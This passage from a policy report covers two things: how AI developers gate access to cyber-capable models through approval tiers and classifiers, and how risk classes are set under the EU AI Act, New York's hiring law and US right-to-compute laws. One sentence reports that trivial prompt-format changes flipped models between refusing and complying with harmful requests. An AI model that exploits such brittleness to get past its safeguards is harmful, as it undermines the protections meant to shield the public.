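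OpenAI now runs the programme under the name Daybreak, with two tiers above standard access. Adults may apply for Daybreak Blue as individuals. Daybreak Red is open only to approved businesses and other organisations, with a few exceptions. GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer security requests from users with Blue approval, but the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra does so only for those with Red. Users need both Red and a further approval for the specialised GPT-6 Cyber.

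Buying a subscription does not guarantee approval, and approval takes effect only when an administrator switches the permissions on. Some safeguards remain even then. Users may test only systems that they own or are authorised to test. Under OpenAI's published contract terms for the programme, a customer whose staff misuse the access must cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities to third parties.

### One model in two versions

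At first, only Glasswing partners could use Mythos Preview. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter classifiers for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When a request triggers them, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in under 5% of sessions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, so price still limited who could use it.

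Anthropic has kept this arrangement, although US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest pair of models, Fable 5.2 for general use and Mythos 5.2 for vetted security teams and life scientists, who apply through separate verification programmes. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos 5.2 users' data for 30 days to monitor safety. Verified security teams can also get broader cyber capabilities on the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models.

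The public version loses little outside the restricted areas. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that trigger the safeguards. The publisher of the reading tutor could build on one of the most capable models without being vetted. If the whole model had a single risk class, Anthropic would have had to either withhold it from the publisher or offer its attack skills to everyone. Classifiers let Anthropic sort each request separately. This depends on the classifiers working, and as late as 2 June Anthropic had said that it did not have strong enough safeguards for such a release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

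In August Anthropic added a way to use Mythos without prompting it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer of a security product may receive only a result, such as a suggested patch, while the model runs in the background, so the customer cannot ask it for an attack. Claude Security began to work this way for companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

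### Companies as gatekeepers

In both programmes, a private company decides who gets a capability that could protect a competitor or a hospital. JPMorganChase was the only major bank on Glasswing's published list. Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* reports that four other large banks got access for testing at the urging of US officials. Private lobbying by officials is a poor substitute for published criteria, because a bank without government contacts has no comparable way to get access.

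How unfair this is depends on what the chosen organisation does with the model. If Mozilla uses it to fix Firefox, everyone who uses the browser benefits, including people at companies that Anthropic turned down, so choosing suppliers of widely used software is easy to defend. A bank that uses it to secure its own systems mostly protects itself and its customers, and gains an advantage over banks still waiting for access. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that badly designed tiers could widen such gaps and lead to lawsuits.

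OpenAI's open application process reduces the problem but does not remove it. Its reviewers consider an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion favours organisations that are already influential, so a small security firm could meet all the others and still be turned down.

An "AI driver's licence" would take part of this decision away from the companies by licensing users instead of developers. In one detailed version, an international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would enforce them. Applicants would show identification, take an online course of roughly 5 to 12 hours and pass a test. Providers would face penalties if they didn't check that each user had a licence. The licence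 would be permanent unless new models made it necessary to retrain users.

A bank and a freelance researcher would then have to meet the same standard, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can promise. But this version would require a licence for systems in the EU's high-risk class, which is poorly suited to the purpose. A recruiter would need a licence to use the ranking tool, while an attacker could use the flaw-finder without one because it fits none of the EU's eight areas. The three-tier accessibility model proposed in 2026 would instead base its conditions for users on how powerful the system is.

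A course would probably help the recruiter, who might learn not to trust the scores too much. It would do little against a criminal, who can pass a test as easily as anyone else. For the flaw-finder, an exam is less useful than checks on identity and on permission to test a system, and logs that allow the provider to withdraw access. A licence also fails where no provider controls the user's access to the model, as with open weights. A licence to use a model, like a driving licence that does not come with a car, would give the user no right to be supplied with one.

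### Small defenders

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber capabilities. The 200 or so in Glasswing by June were at most about one in a thousand of these. Ee and Kraprayoon are most worried about "trailing-edge" organisations such as hospitals, utilities and port authorities. These hold sensitive data or run essential systems, but have old software and cannot match the salaries that banks pay security experts. Many have been safe partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, and cheap AI attacks would end that protection.

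The objection is only partly fair to Anthropic, because it added water and healthcare companies in June and began to offer results without direct access in August. The August change probably helps a small hospital more, which has no use for a raw model but may already pay for a security product that could run on one. Someone at the hospital still has to test and install each patch without interrupting care.

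OpenAI does not let approved users extend their access to customers or build it into products for them, and it refers companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme. This restriction makes misuse easier to trace, but it is an obstacle for security firms that serve many small clients. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy would give such firms high priority for access, because one approval can protect hundreds of organisations.

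Ee and Kraprayoon argue that neither company has a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the defenders who need it most, and that markets will be slow to meet this need because these customers are few and all different. They want governments to decide which defenders to help first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install the tools. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals, with a simulated hospital network for testing.

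Managed access gives defenders limited time to prepare. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models have trailed the frontier by about eight months. A hospital that is still looking for security staff after that time will face attackers using open-weight models, which no provider can stop them from using.

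## How reliably systems can be sorted, 2023 to 2026

Before the AI Act passed, researchers began applying its risk classes to real products. They had one official figure to compare their results with, the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk.

### The share of high-risk systems

The first large attempt to sort systems under the EU AI Act was appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, took 106 examples from its public library of business uses. For each one, its staff asked whether it was an AI system, whether the Act covered it, whether the Act banned it and, if not, whether it was high-risk. They used the drafts of the Act then under negotiation.

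| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

If every unclear system turned out to be high-risk, the high-risk share would be 58%. Systems for some business functions were much easier to sort than others. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk, and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were low-risk. In accounting and finance, three were high-risk, seven were unclear and none was clearly low-risk.

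Most of the doubt came from a few legal terms. Banks must look for money laundering, for example, and appliedAI couldn't tell whether a bank's detection software therefore works "on behalf of" the police. It also couldn't tell whether software counts as a safety component if a backup would prevent harm when the software fails.

The sample is weak evidence about the market, because appliedAI chose its examples from public sources as illustrations. It is better evidence of how clear the drafts were, since people who had studied the rules and wanted to classify the systems could not do so for two in five. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, which holds the results, notes that the analysis did not consider the exceptions in Article 6(3), so some of the 19 high-risk systems might no longer count as high-risk.

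appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) applied the final Act to 628 German AI start-ups. An AI search tool collected 2,451 uses from the companies' websites, five language models voted on the class of each use, and two people reviewed the results. The institute then counted each start-up under its riskiest use. It could not classify 69 of them. Of the other 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk.

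The institute's numbers don't establish its conclusion that the Commission's estimate does not apply to German AI start-ups. The Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, whereas the institute counted companies and classed each by the riskiest of about four uses. If each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had one high-risk use, about 6% of the 2,451 uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. The real share is probably higher, since a company that sells one hiring tool may well sell another. But the institute also ignored the Article 6(3) exceptions, which would lower the share.

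Some start-ups could not be classified because their websites left out details that affect the risk class. Software that predicts battery failures might be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure. Shift-planning software might be low-risk if it uses only expected customer numbers, but high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics.

### Agreement between classifiers

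appliedAI asked in 2023 whether different people would classify the same system in the same way, but neither of its studies reports a rate of agreement. A small experiment gives a first idea. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, had five AI ethics experts classify two open-source systems. One was a hiring tool that ranks CVs, much like the ranking tool in this report's examples. The other was a medical imaging tool that outlines organs in scans and also predicts statistics about the patient's body.

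All five experts put the hiring tool in the high-risk class. For the imaging tool, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. The researchers had picked the imaging tool because the fact that decides its class is open to dispute, so it represents hard cases rather than the average product. The experts also rated a classification that software had already made, which may have influenced their own.

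Missing information probably contributed to the disagreement about the class. The software looked for 44 facts in each system's documentation but left 39 blank for the imaging tool. A majority of the experts accepted every fact it did propose, yet they still disagreed about the class.

Some developers also find it hard to classify their own systems. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built an online questionnaire that leads users through the Act's tests. They first watched 11 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff classify their own AI projects, then had another 67 do it unobserved. Of the 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine named the question about whether other EU product law requires an outside assessment. To answer it, an engineer has to know the scope and procedures of about 20 laws.

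The observed group also struggled with the terms "AI system" and "safety component". Several people misread the questions about banned practices because they considered possible misuse of their system, when the test concerns its intended use. Schnitzer and colleagues measured difficulty and confidence but had no answer key, so their results give no error rate. The 46 people who reported no difficulty may still have chosen the wrong class.

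Automated classifiers do have measured error rates. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested one on invented scenarios. It was correct for 82% of the scenarios it labelled high-risk (its precision) and found 88% of the scenarios that were actually high-risk (its recall). It had more trouble separating limited risk from minimal risk, which the Act defines less clearly. Invented scenarios are easier to classify because they usually contain the necessary facts, which real documentation often lacks.

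The five language models in the start-up study made mostly cautious mistakes. They flagged 49 of the 270 low-risk companies as high-risk and missed none of the 142 that the reviewers considered high-risk. But the reviewers saw the models' labels before deciding, and an unsure reviewer can easily accept a label already given, so the models may have missed some high-risk companies.

### Why a good test still flags many harmless systems

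Suppose a regulator has to sort 1,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous. Its test catches 90% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged as high-risk | Passed as low-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

If 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, a test that is right nine times out of ten for both dangerous and harmless systems would flag 90 of each and miss 10 dangerous ones. Half of its warnings would be false because harmless systems outnumber dangerous ones nine to one. If only 10 of the 1,000 were dangerous, the same test would flag 9 of them along with 99 harmless systems, and 92% of its warnings would be false.

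A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one high-risk product. If that figure held for all 90 harmless systems wrongly classed as high-risk, their makers would spend between €19 million and €29 million on unnecessary compliance.

A second test can reduce one kind of mistake, but the regulator has to choose which. The figures in this table hold if the second test is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently.

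| Procedure | Dangerous systems passed | Harmless systems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 10 | 90 |
| Retest the flagged systems and clear those that pass | 19 | 9 |
| Retest the passed systems and flag those that fail | 1 | 171 |

Errors in real tests are rarely independent. Two reviewers who read the same incomplete documentation tend to misjudge the same systems, so a second review would help less than the table suggests.

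### When companies classify themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves employers to decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

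Two employers could buy the same ranking tool and have different duties. An employer needs an audit if the score is the most important factor in its decisions, but not if it weighs the score equally with the interview. Outsiders can't see how either employer weighs the score.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. An employer without an audit hasn't necessarily broken the law. It might not use such a tool, or it might have decided that its tool falls outside the rules. The researchers could therefore count the employers that complied but not those that failed to, a situation they call "null compliance." Gerchick, Metaxa and colleagues (2025) later tried to collect every public audit from the law's first 16 months and found only 116.

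Nearly all the audits that employers did publish reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio compares the selection rates of two groups, so if a tool advances 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio is 0.76. An American rule of thumb treats a ratio under 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but a low ratio could help someone sue the employer. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that employers were probably publishing favourable audits and withholding the others, since lawyers may advise that breaking the city's law is less risky than publishing evidence for a lawsuit.

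Official checks did little to correct this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. The city's enforcement agency had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls about hiring tools that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached it.

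appliedAI expected European companies to do the opposite and choose the high-risk class when in doubt. Both predictions can be right, because the choice depends on how likely a company is to be caught and what follows if it is. New York's fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, but an employer that stays silent has little reason to expect one.

The EU leaves companies less discretion than New York does. Recruiters cannot change the ranking tool's class by giving its scores less weight, and a provider that uses an Article 6(3) exception must register. But a provider that decides its product is not on the Annex III list leaves no record, and officials would have the same difficulty as the students in New York.

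### Acceptable risk has no number

More staff and better guidance would reduce these errors, but they also occur because regulators have not said what they are measuring. In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour, or once in a billion hours. *Bounding the Black Box* notes that AI law has no comparable figure and proposes a way to use one.

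An authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the conditions in which it applies. An assessor would estimate the system's failure rate without examining the system's internal workings. For a car's braking system, the assessor might take an image of a pedestrian, make many slightly altered copies and record the system's confidence in its most likely wrong answer for each copy. The assessor would fit a statistical distribution to these scores and calculate how often they would cross a set limit. On networks small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were within 1% of the true rate.

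The method suits a braking system, where everyone can agree on what a failure is. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks, so it would be of little use in assessing the flaw-finder. Its statistical assumption also doesn't hold for every kind of input. Ordinary tests of language models can be fragile too. *Bounding the Black Box* cites research in which trivial changes to a prompt's format switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time. A regulator could therefore put the same model in a different class depending on how the test prompts were formatted.

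*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* points out that assessors must decide which event they are measuring before they can estimate its probability. Suppose the ranking tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000. The risk to each applicant is 0.1%, but if 10,000 people apply, the chance that it wrongly rejects at least one of them is almost 100%. The Act's definition of risk doesn't specify which figure to use or how to compare a lost interview with a breach of privacy, though both may affect fundamental rights.

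Legislators can avoid these calculations by fixing the classes in advance, as the EU mostly did. The legal scholar Ebers, whom *Bounding the Black Box* cites, objects that such categories are inflexible. A list will include some harmless products and omit some dangerous ones, whatever the evidence about each. The usual defence is that a company can look up its duties without doing a statistical analysis. This is a good argument for fixed classes in the case of the ranking tool, which all five experts classified the same way. It is much weaker for the 42 systems that appliedAI could not place, because their makers would have been bound by fixed classes without knowing which one applied.

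### When a system changes

A correct label can also become outdated when the system changes. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", so someone has to decide whether an updated system is still the same one. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, Ferrario (2026) gives the example of software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it every night for about a month, adds constraints to protect older patients and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers also make changes. The provider insists it is still the same system because its accuracy is stable, but many of the doctors think it needs a full reassessment.

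Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if its function, the requirements that define its proper working, and the degree to which it meets them do not change. The provider added fairness and explanation requirements, so by this standard the hospital's system has probably become a new one, unless the original documentation provided for those additions. The test gives the doctors and the provider specific criteria to argue about. Taken literally, it is too strict, because almost any retraining changes performance a little. A regulator would have to set a tolerance, which again means deciding how much additional risk is acceptable.

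The provider in Ferrario's example has licensed its software to twelve healthcare institutions. If each adapts its copy, an assessment of one copy may no longer apply to the others. Ferrario argues that the Act has a rule for one system changing over time but no general test of whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same. This matters to officials and providers because, when one institution reports a dangerous fault, they need to know which of the other eleven to warn.

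### How lawmakers responded

The EU responded mainly by allowing more time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
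|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as the ranking tool | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels has only gained time. For sorting, this is mostly right. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, one of the terms that had confused practitioners, but it set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and still left providers to classify their own systems.

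Guidance could settle more of the unclear cases than the Omnibus did. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May, and the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry was still commenting on it on 20 July. The later start dates give companies a chance to read the final version before they must comply.

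Colorado also postponed its 2024 AI Act, which defined a system as high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or healthcare. Developers and users of these systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Whether a hiring tool is a "substantial factor" depends on how the employer uses it, much as with New York's "substantially assists". In August 2025 legislators moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, which gave them another regular session to rewrite the act.

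South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its "high-impact" class covers AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. A company must check in advance whether its system belongs to this class, and it may ask the science ministry to confirm. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

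The South Korean confirmation procedure is a sensible way to handle unclear cases. A start-up unsure whether its battery software is high-risk could get a ruling before spending a year's budget on compliance. But the ministry can also make mistakes, and it will see only the systems that companies choose to submit, which gives a company little reason to ask if it expects an unwelcome ruling.

### If the label also decided access

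Under these laws, customers can still buy a harmless product that is wrongly classed as high-risk. Misclassification would matter more if the public had a right to use everything in the low-risk class and only approved users could use the rest.

In the example of 1,000 systems, the public would lose the right to use 90 harmless ones. If the reading tutor were among them, its publisher could no longer fix the problem by paying for an assessment, and children without approval could not use it. Everyone would also gain the right to use the ten dangerous systems that passed. An authority that discovered the mistake would have to change the label before it could restrict access, and that would be too late if a developer had already released open weights.

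The choice between the two kinds of retest would also become harder. Retesting the flagged systems would return 81 harmless ones to the public, but would also release another nine dangerous ones. Retesting the systems that passed would keep nine dangerous ones from the public, but would also restrict another 81 harmless ones. A regulator can reasonably accept many false alarms when each leads only to paperwork, but it has less reason to when each takes a useful product away from people who had no part in classifying it.

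If a low-risk label brought guaranteed customers as well as lower compliance costs, companies would also have a stronger motive to describe their products in whatever way kept them in the low class. New York's experience suggests that officials would struggle to notice when they did. A state could require an independent check before granting access rights, but someone would then have to check hundreds of low-risk systems that now need no review.

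Unclear cases would need their own rule. appliedAI could leave 42 of its 106 systems unclassified because no decision depended on the answer, but an official deciding who may use those systems would have to classify them. Treating them all as high-risk would bring the restricted share of the sample to 58%, and treating them all as low-risk would open some systems to everyone before anyone knew what they could do.

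## State laws protecting the use of computing, 2025 to 2026

Some American legislators have sought to protect access to AI by making it harder for government to restrict people's use of computers. Supporters call this a "right to compute". Unlike publicly funded access, it does not require anyone to supply AI.

Montana passed the first such law, Senate Bill 212. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April 2025, and it took effect immediately. The bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, had earlier passed a law protecting cryptocurrency miners, according to *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), an analysis by MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills. The law's text is nearly identical to the *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from ALEC, a conservative group that supplies drafts to state legislators.

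### What the Montana law protects

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects the right to own and use "computational resources" for lawful purposes. The definition covers hardware, software, algorithms, machine learning and any other digital or analogue tool that helps to process data. It includes a laptop, a data centre and the reading tutor.

Government may still restrict these things, but any limit must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This test has three parts:

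- **Compelling interest:** the aim must be "of the highest order in protecting the public", and government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. The Act gives four examples: risk policies for infrastructure that AI controls, action against fraud and deception, protection from people who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes, and action against nuisances from data centres. Other aims can qualify too.
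- **Narrow tailoring:** the restriction must cover little beyond the problem it addresses.
- **Demonstrable necessity:** government needs evidence that the restriction is necessary. A plausible worry is not enough.

MultiState identifies this as "strict scrutiny", the hardest test American courts apply to a law. Courts generally reserve it for laws that limit rights such as free speech, and the government has the burden of proof. For most business regulation, courts ask only whether the legislature had a rational basis.

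The test applies to state and local laws, rules, policies, tests and permits, so it clearly covers an AI licence. But one clause is ambiguous. The Act describes a restriction on lawful computing as one "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A company would read this as a comment on all such restrictions, but a city's lawyers could read it as an extra condition, requiring the company to prove an infringement first. A rule on a data centre's water use has little to do with expression, so the court's reading of the clause could decide such a case.

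### Two risk classes in one law

The Act also requires organisations to write a reasonable risk-management policy if they use a "critical" AI system that controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. They must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST, unless they already have a plan that meets federal requirements. MultiState counts 22 kinds of critical facility in Montana law, including power plants and water systems.

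Montana's Act, which is meant to limit regulation, sorts AI into two classes, one with a single duty and one with none. Its wording resembles that of stricter laws. A system is critical if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a phrase that also appears in Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Montana's Act does not define the phrase. Four of its exceptions, including those for narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work, closely match Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act. Unlike the EU's Act, it does not bar systems that profile people from using these exceptions, and it does not require anyone to register.

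Montana also exempts cybersecurity software and any chatbot whose usage policy forbids unlawful content. A power company that lets an AI system decide which districts lose electricity during a shortage needs a risk policy. If its operators instead ask a general chatbot and cut power to the same districts on its advice, the company may not need one.

The duty is also light, because the policy is due only after the system is in use, and the Act sets no deadline or penalty and names no agency to check the policy. The original bill would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return the facility to human control. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill, but Lee and Castro (2025), in *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations*, list human control among the law's provisions.

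### Bills in other states

New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 1124* (2026) uses almost the same test and adds privacy to property and expression as a basis for the right. It forbids restricting lawful computing "or otherwise" infringing those rights. This wording avoids Montana's ambiguity, so a challenger would not have to prove a separate infringement. The bill has no infrastructure duty. The House passed it in March 2026 after a 15–0 committee vote, but the Senate sent it to interim study in May, according to the official record, New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026).

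The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would protect developing and deploying AI as well as using it, so a company could more easily challenge a rule on training models. It explicitly names permit requirements. However, it would bind only state agencies and local governments, and it expressly excludes the legislature. The standard is also slightly easier for government to meet. Under Ohio's definition of a compelling interest, the test is whether government could achieve its aim without burdening lawful computing at all, while under Montana's it is whether a lighter burden would be enough. The Ohio bill includes an infrastructure duty much like Montana's, but the required policy would be due before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards.

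Lee and Castro describe Idaho's bill, by contrast, as barring state and local laws that disrupt the development, training or use of AI, on the theory that a general-purpose technology should not face special rules. The bill went to a committee in February 2025, and Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill 1067* (2025) lists no action after that. Idaho has since enacted a law specifically for chatbots.

Arizona enacted a much narrower protection two days after Montana. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2342* (2025) bars cities, towns and counties from restricting an individual's lawful use of computing power at home. A second Arizona bill would have stopped state agencies from writing AI rules unless the legislature had asked them to address a specific harm. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2592* reports that the governor vetoed it, calling it redundant and a barrier to responsible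 adoption of AI.

| Measure | Whom it would restrain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Montana SB 212 | State and local government | Signed April 2025 |
| Arizona HB 2342 | Local government, for computing at home | Signed April 2025 |
| Arizona HB 2592 | State agencies | Vetoed June 2026 |
| New Hampshire HB 1124 | State and local government | Sent to interim study May 2026 |
| Ohio HB 392 | State agencies and local government | Approved by a House committee June 2026 |
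| Idaho SB 1067 | State and local government | Stalled in committee February 2025 |

Of these, only the Montana law and the narrower Arizona one were in force by December 2026. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025) lists no action on the Ohio bill after the June committee report. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislative session ends this month. A similar bill in South Carolina went to a House committee and stayed there.

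### Two licences under the Montana test

Suppose a Montana agency adopts two rules under a general power to protect the public. One requires a licence for every chatbot, and the other requires one only for models that tests have shown to give real help in building biological or chemical weapons. Both licences are permits that restrict lawful computing, so the agency would have to justify both rules.

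The chatbot licence would very probably fail the Act's test. The agency could cite fraud, which is on the Act's list, or chatbots that respond badly to suicidal users, and either could be a compelling interest. But it would also have to show that nothing less restrictive would work, and Idaho's chatbot law is an obvious alternative. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, that law requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is AI when users might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Operators don't have to wait for approval. The licence is also far too broad. A shop would need one for a chatbot that gives opening hours, as would a student running a model on a laptop, though few such systems defraud or endanger anyone.

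The weapons licence is easier to defend. Preventing mass killing is not on the Act's list, but few interests are more compelling. The rule would not apply to the reading tutor, the ranking tool or nearly all chatbots. A challenger could argue that making such weapons is already a crime, or that the agency could require developers to publish safety plans, as California does. The agency would have a good reply, which is that punishment comes after people have died, a published plan doesn't stop a dangerous release, and a developer cannot recall open weights.

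The agency would have more trouble showing that a state licence was necessary if people in Montana could download an equally capable model from elsewhere, because the licence would then prevent little. It would also have to identify the models that belong in the class. The Act treats a mandatory test as a restriction too, so a duty to test every chatbot would be nearly as hard to defend as licensing them all. The agency could test only models above a compute threshold, but it would then miss small models with dangerous abilities. If its test wrongly flagged many harmless models, the licence would no longer be narrowly tailored.

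Some supporters of these laws would probably object to both licences. Barkley and Chinault, of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, want government to regulate harmful conduct rather than computing capacity. They regard California's vetoed SB 1047 as a step towards infringement because it based duties on a system's scale and capabilities instead of demonstrated harm. The Montana Act is less strict than their position, since it doesn't forbid classifying systems by capability if the government can justify the restriction.

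### Whom the law does not bind

The Act does not change federal law, so developers in Montana would still need a licence for frontier models if Congress required one. Right-to-compute laws differ from federal attempts to override state AI laws because each state imposes the limits on its own officials.

Private companies can still refuse customers, so Anthropic could deny a Montana hospital access to Mythos without breaching the Act. This kind of protection most benefits people who already own a computer and a copy of an open model, and does very little for people who can afford neither.

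A later legislature could also repeal the Act or pass a licensing law that conflicts with it. The Act defines government action to include any state law, but an ordinary statute cannot bind later legislatures. In its findings, the Montana Legislature tries to give the right a firmer basis by tying it to the property and free-expression clauses of the state constitution, but courts interpret those clauses and don't have to agree. A constitutional amendment would bind later legislatures. New Hampshire's House rejected a proposed amendment in January 2026, after a committee had voted 17–0 against it, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *CACR6* (2025).

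The phrase "lawful purposes" may create another gap. A legislature that banned the use of AI for therapy could argue that the Act no longer protected this use. A court might reject that argument, since accepting it would let government avoid the test by banning an activity.

### The case for and against

Supporters defend these laws on grounds of property, expression and innovation. Barkley and Chinault compare computers to the printing press, which Americans could own and use for experiments without asking permission. They add that regulators cannot foresee useful discoveries, and give the example of a Japanese bakery owner whose attempt to solve a checkout problem later helped cancer patients. This is a good argument against licensing ordinary software. Rogers's results for medical devices partly support it, at least for familiar products.

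The argument from expression is less convincing when applied to everything the Act covers. Montana's Senate Republicans declare that "Computation is speech" (Schmauch, *Groundbreaking ‘Right to Compute’ legislation signed into law*). That is plausible for someone who writes or programs with AI, but much less so for the noise from a data centre's cooling fans, and the Act applies the same test to rules on both. The property argument covers both cases, but governments routinely limit what people may do with land and cars without having to pass such a strict test.

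Critics of right-to-compute laws fear that lawsuits will delay safety rules. *'Right-to-Compute' Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*, an article from the news site VKTR shared by the forum user ohjeez (2026), predicts challenges to pre-release safety tests, bias audits and transparency requirements, and suggests that rules could be on hold while courts consider the challenges. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* replies that such laws do not excuse harmful conduct and still let government act against scams, deepfakes and data-centre nuisances. That is true of the examples it lists, but they don't include safety tests or bias audits. A lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend a rule; the challenger must usually persuade a judge to block it. Still, a small town may drop a legally defensible rule because it can't afford the lawyers.

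The other main complaint is that the largest companies benefit most. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports critics' concern that these laws will mainly protect corporations from state and local regulation of AI projects. Supporters answer that the right also covers phones, laptops and home servers, and that government may still act against nuisances from data centres. But Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act* quotes the policy director of the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank that backed the Act, as saying it would help make the state "a world-class destination for AI and Data Center investment". Legislators can protect people computing at home without giving data centres the same protection, as Arizona's law does.

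Data centres are also where the Montana Act has met the most resistance. In September 2026 local officials complained that it was hampering their power to regulate unpopular development (Vanderby, 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*). The next month Missoula's city council tightened its zoning rules for data centres. A local company, CubCloud AI, then sued, arguing that the city's ban on data centres violates the Act (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The city can rely on the Act's exception for nuisances, but a ban is harder to defend as narrowly tailored than a limit on noise would be. In November, before any ruling, Missoula County's commissioners told staff to draft stricter data-centre rules for the county (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula County moves forward with data center regulations*).

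## Proposals to guarantee everyone access to AI, 2025 to 2026

From 2025, several researchers, an OpenAI executive and a few governments went further than right-to-compute laws and argued that everyone should be given access to AI. Their plans differ on what people would be entitled to, who would provide it, and who would pay. Few specify which AI systems would qualify.

### When access becomes a right

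*Access to Generative AI* (Reslan, Malfacini and Chen, 2026) says that new technologies often start as luxuries, become cheap and widespread, and turn into rights once people who lack them can no longer take a meaningful part in society. By this test, a technology can become a right without improving. For example, once employers and doctors expect to reach everyone by telephone, a household without one is worse off than it was when telephones were rare.

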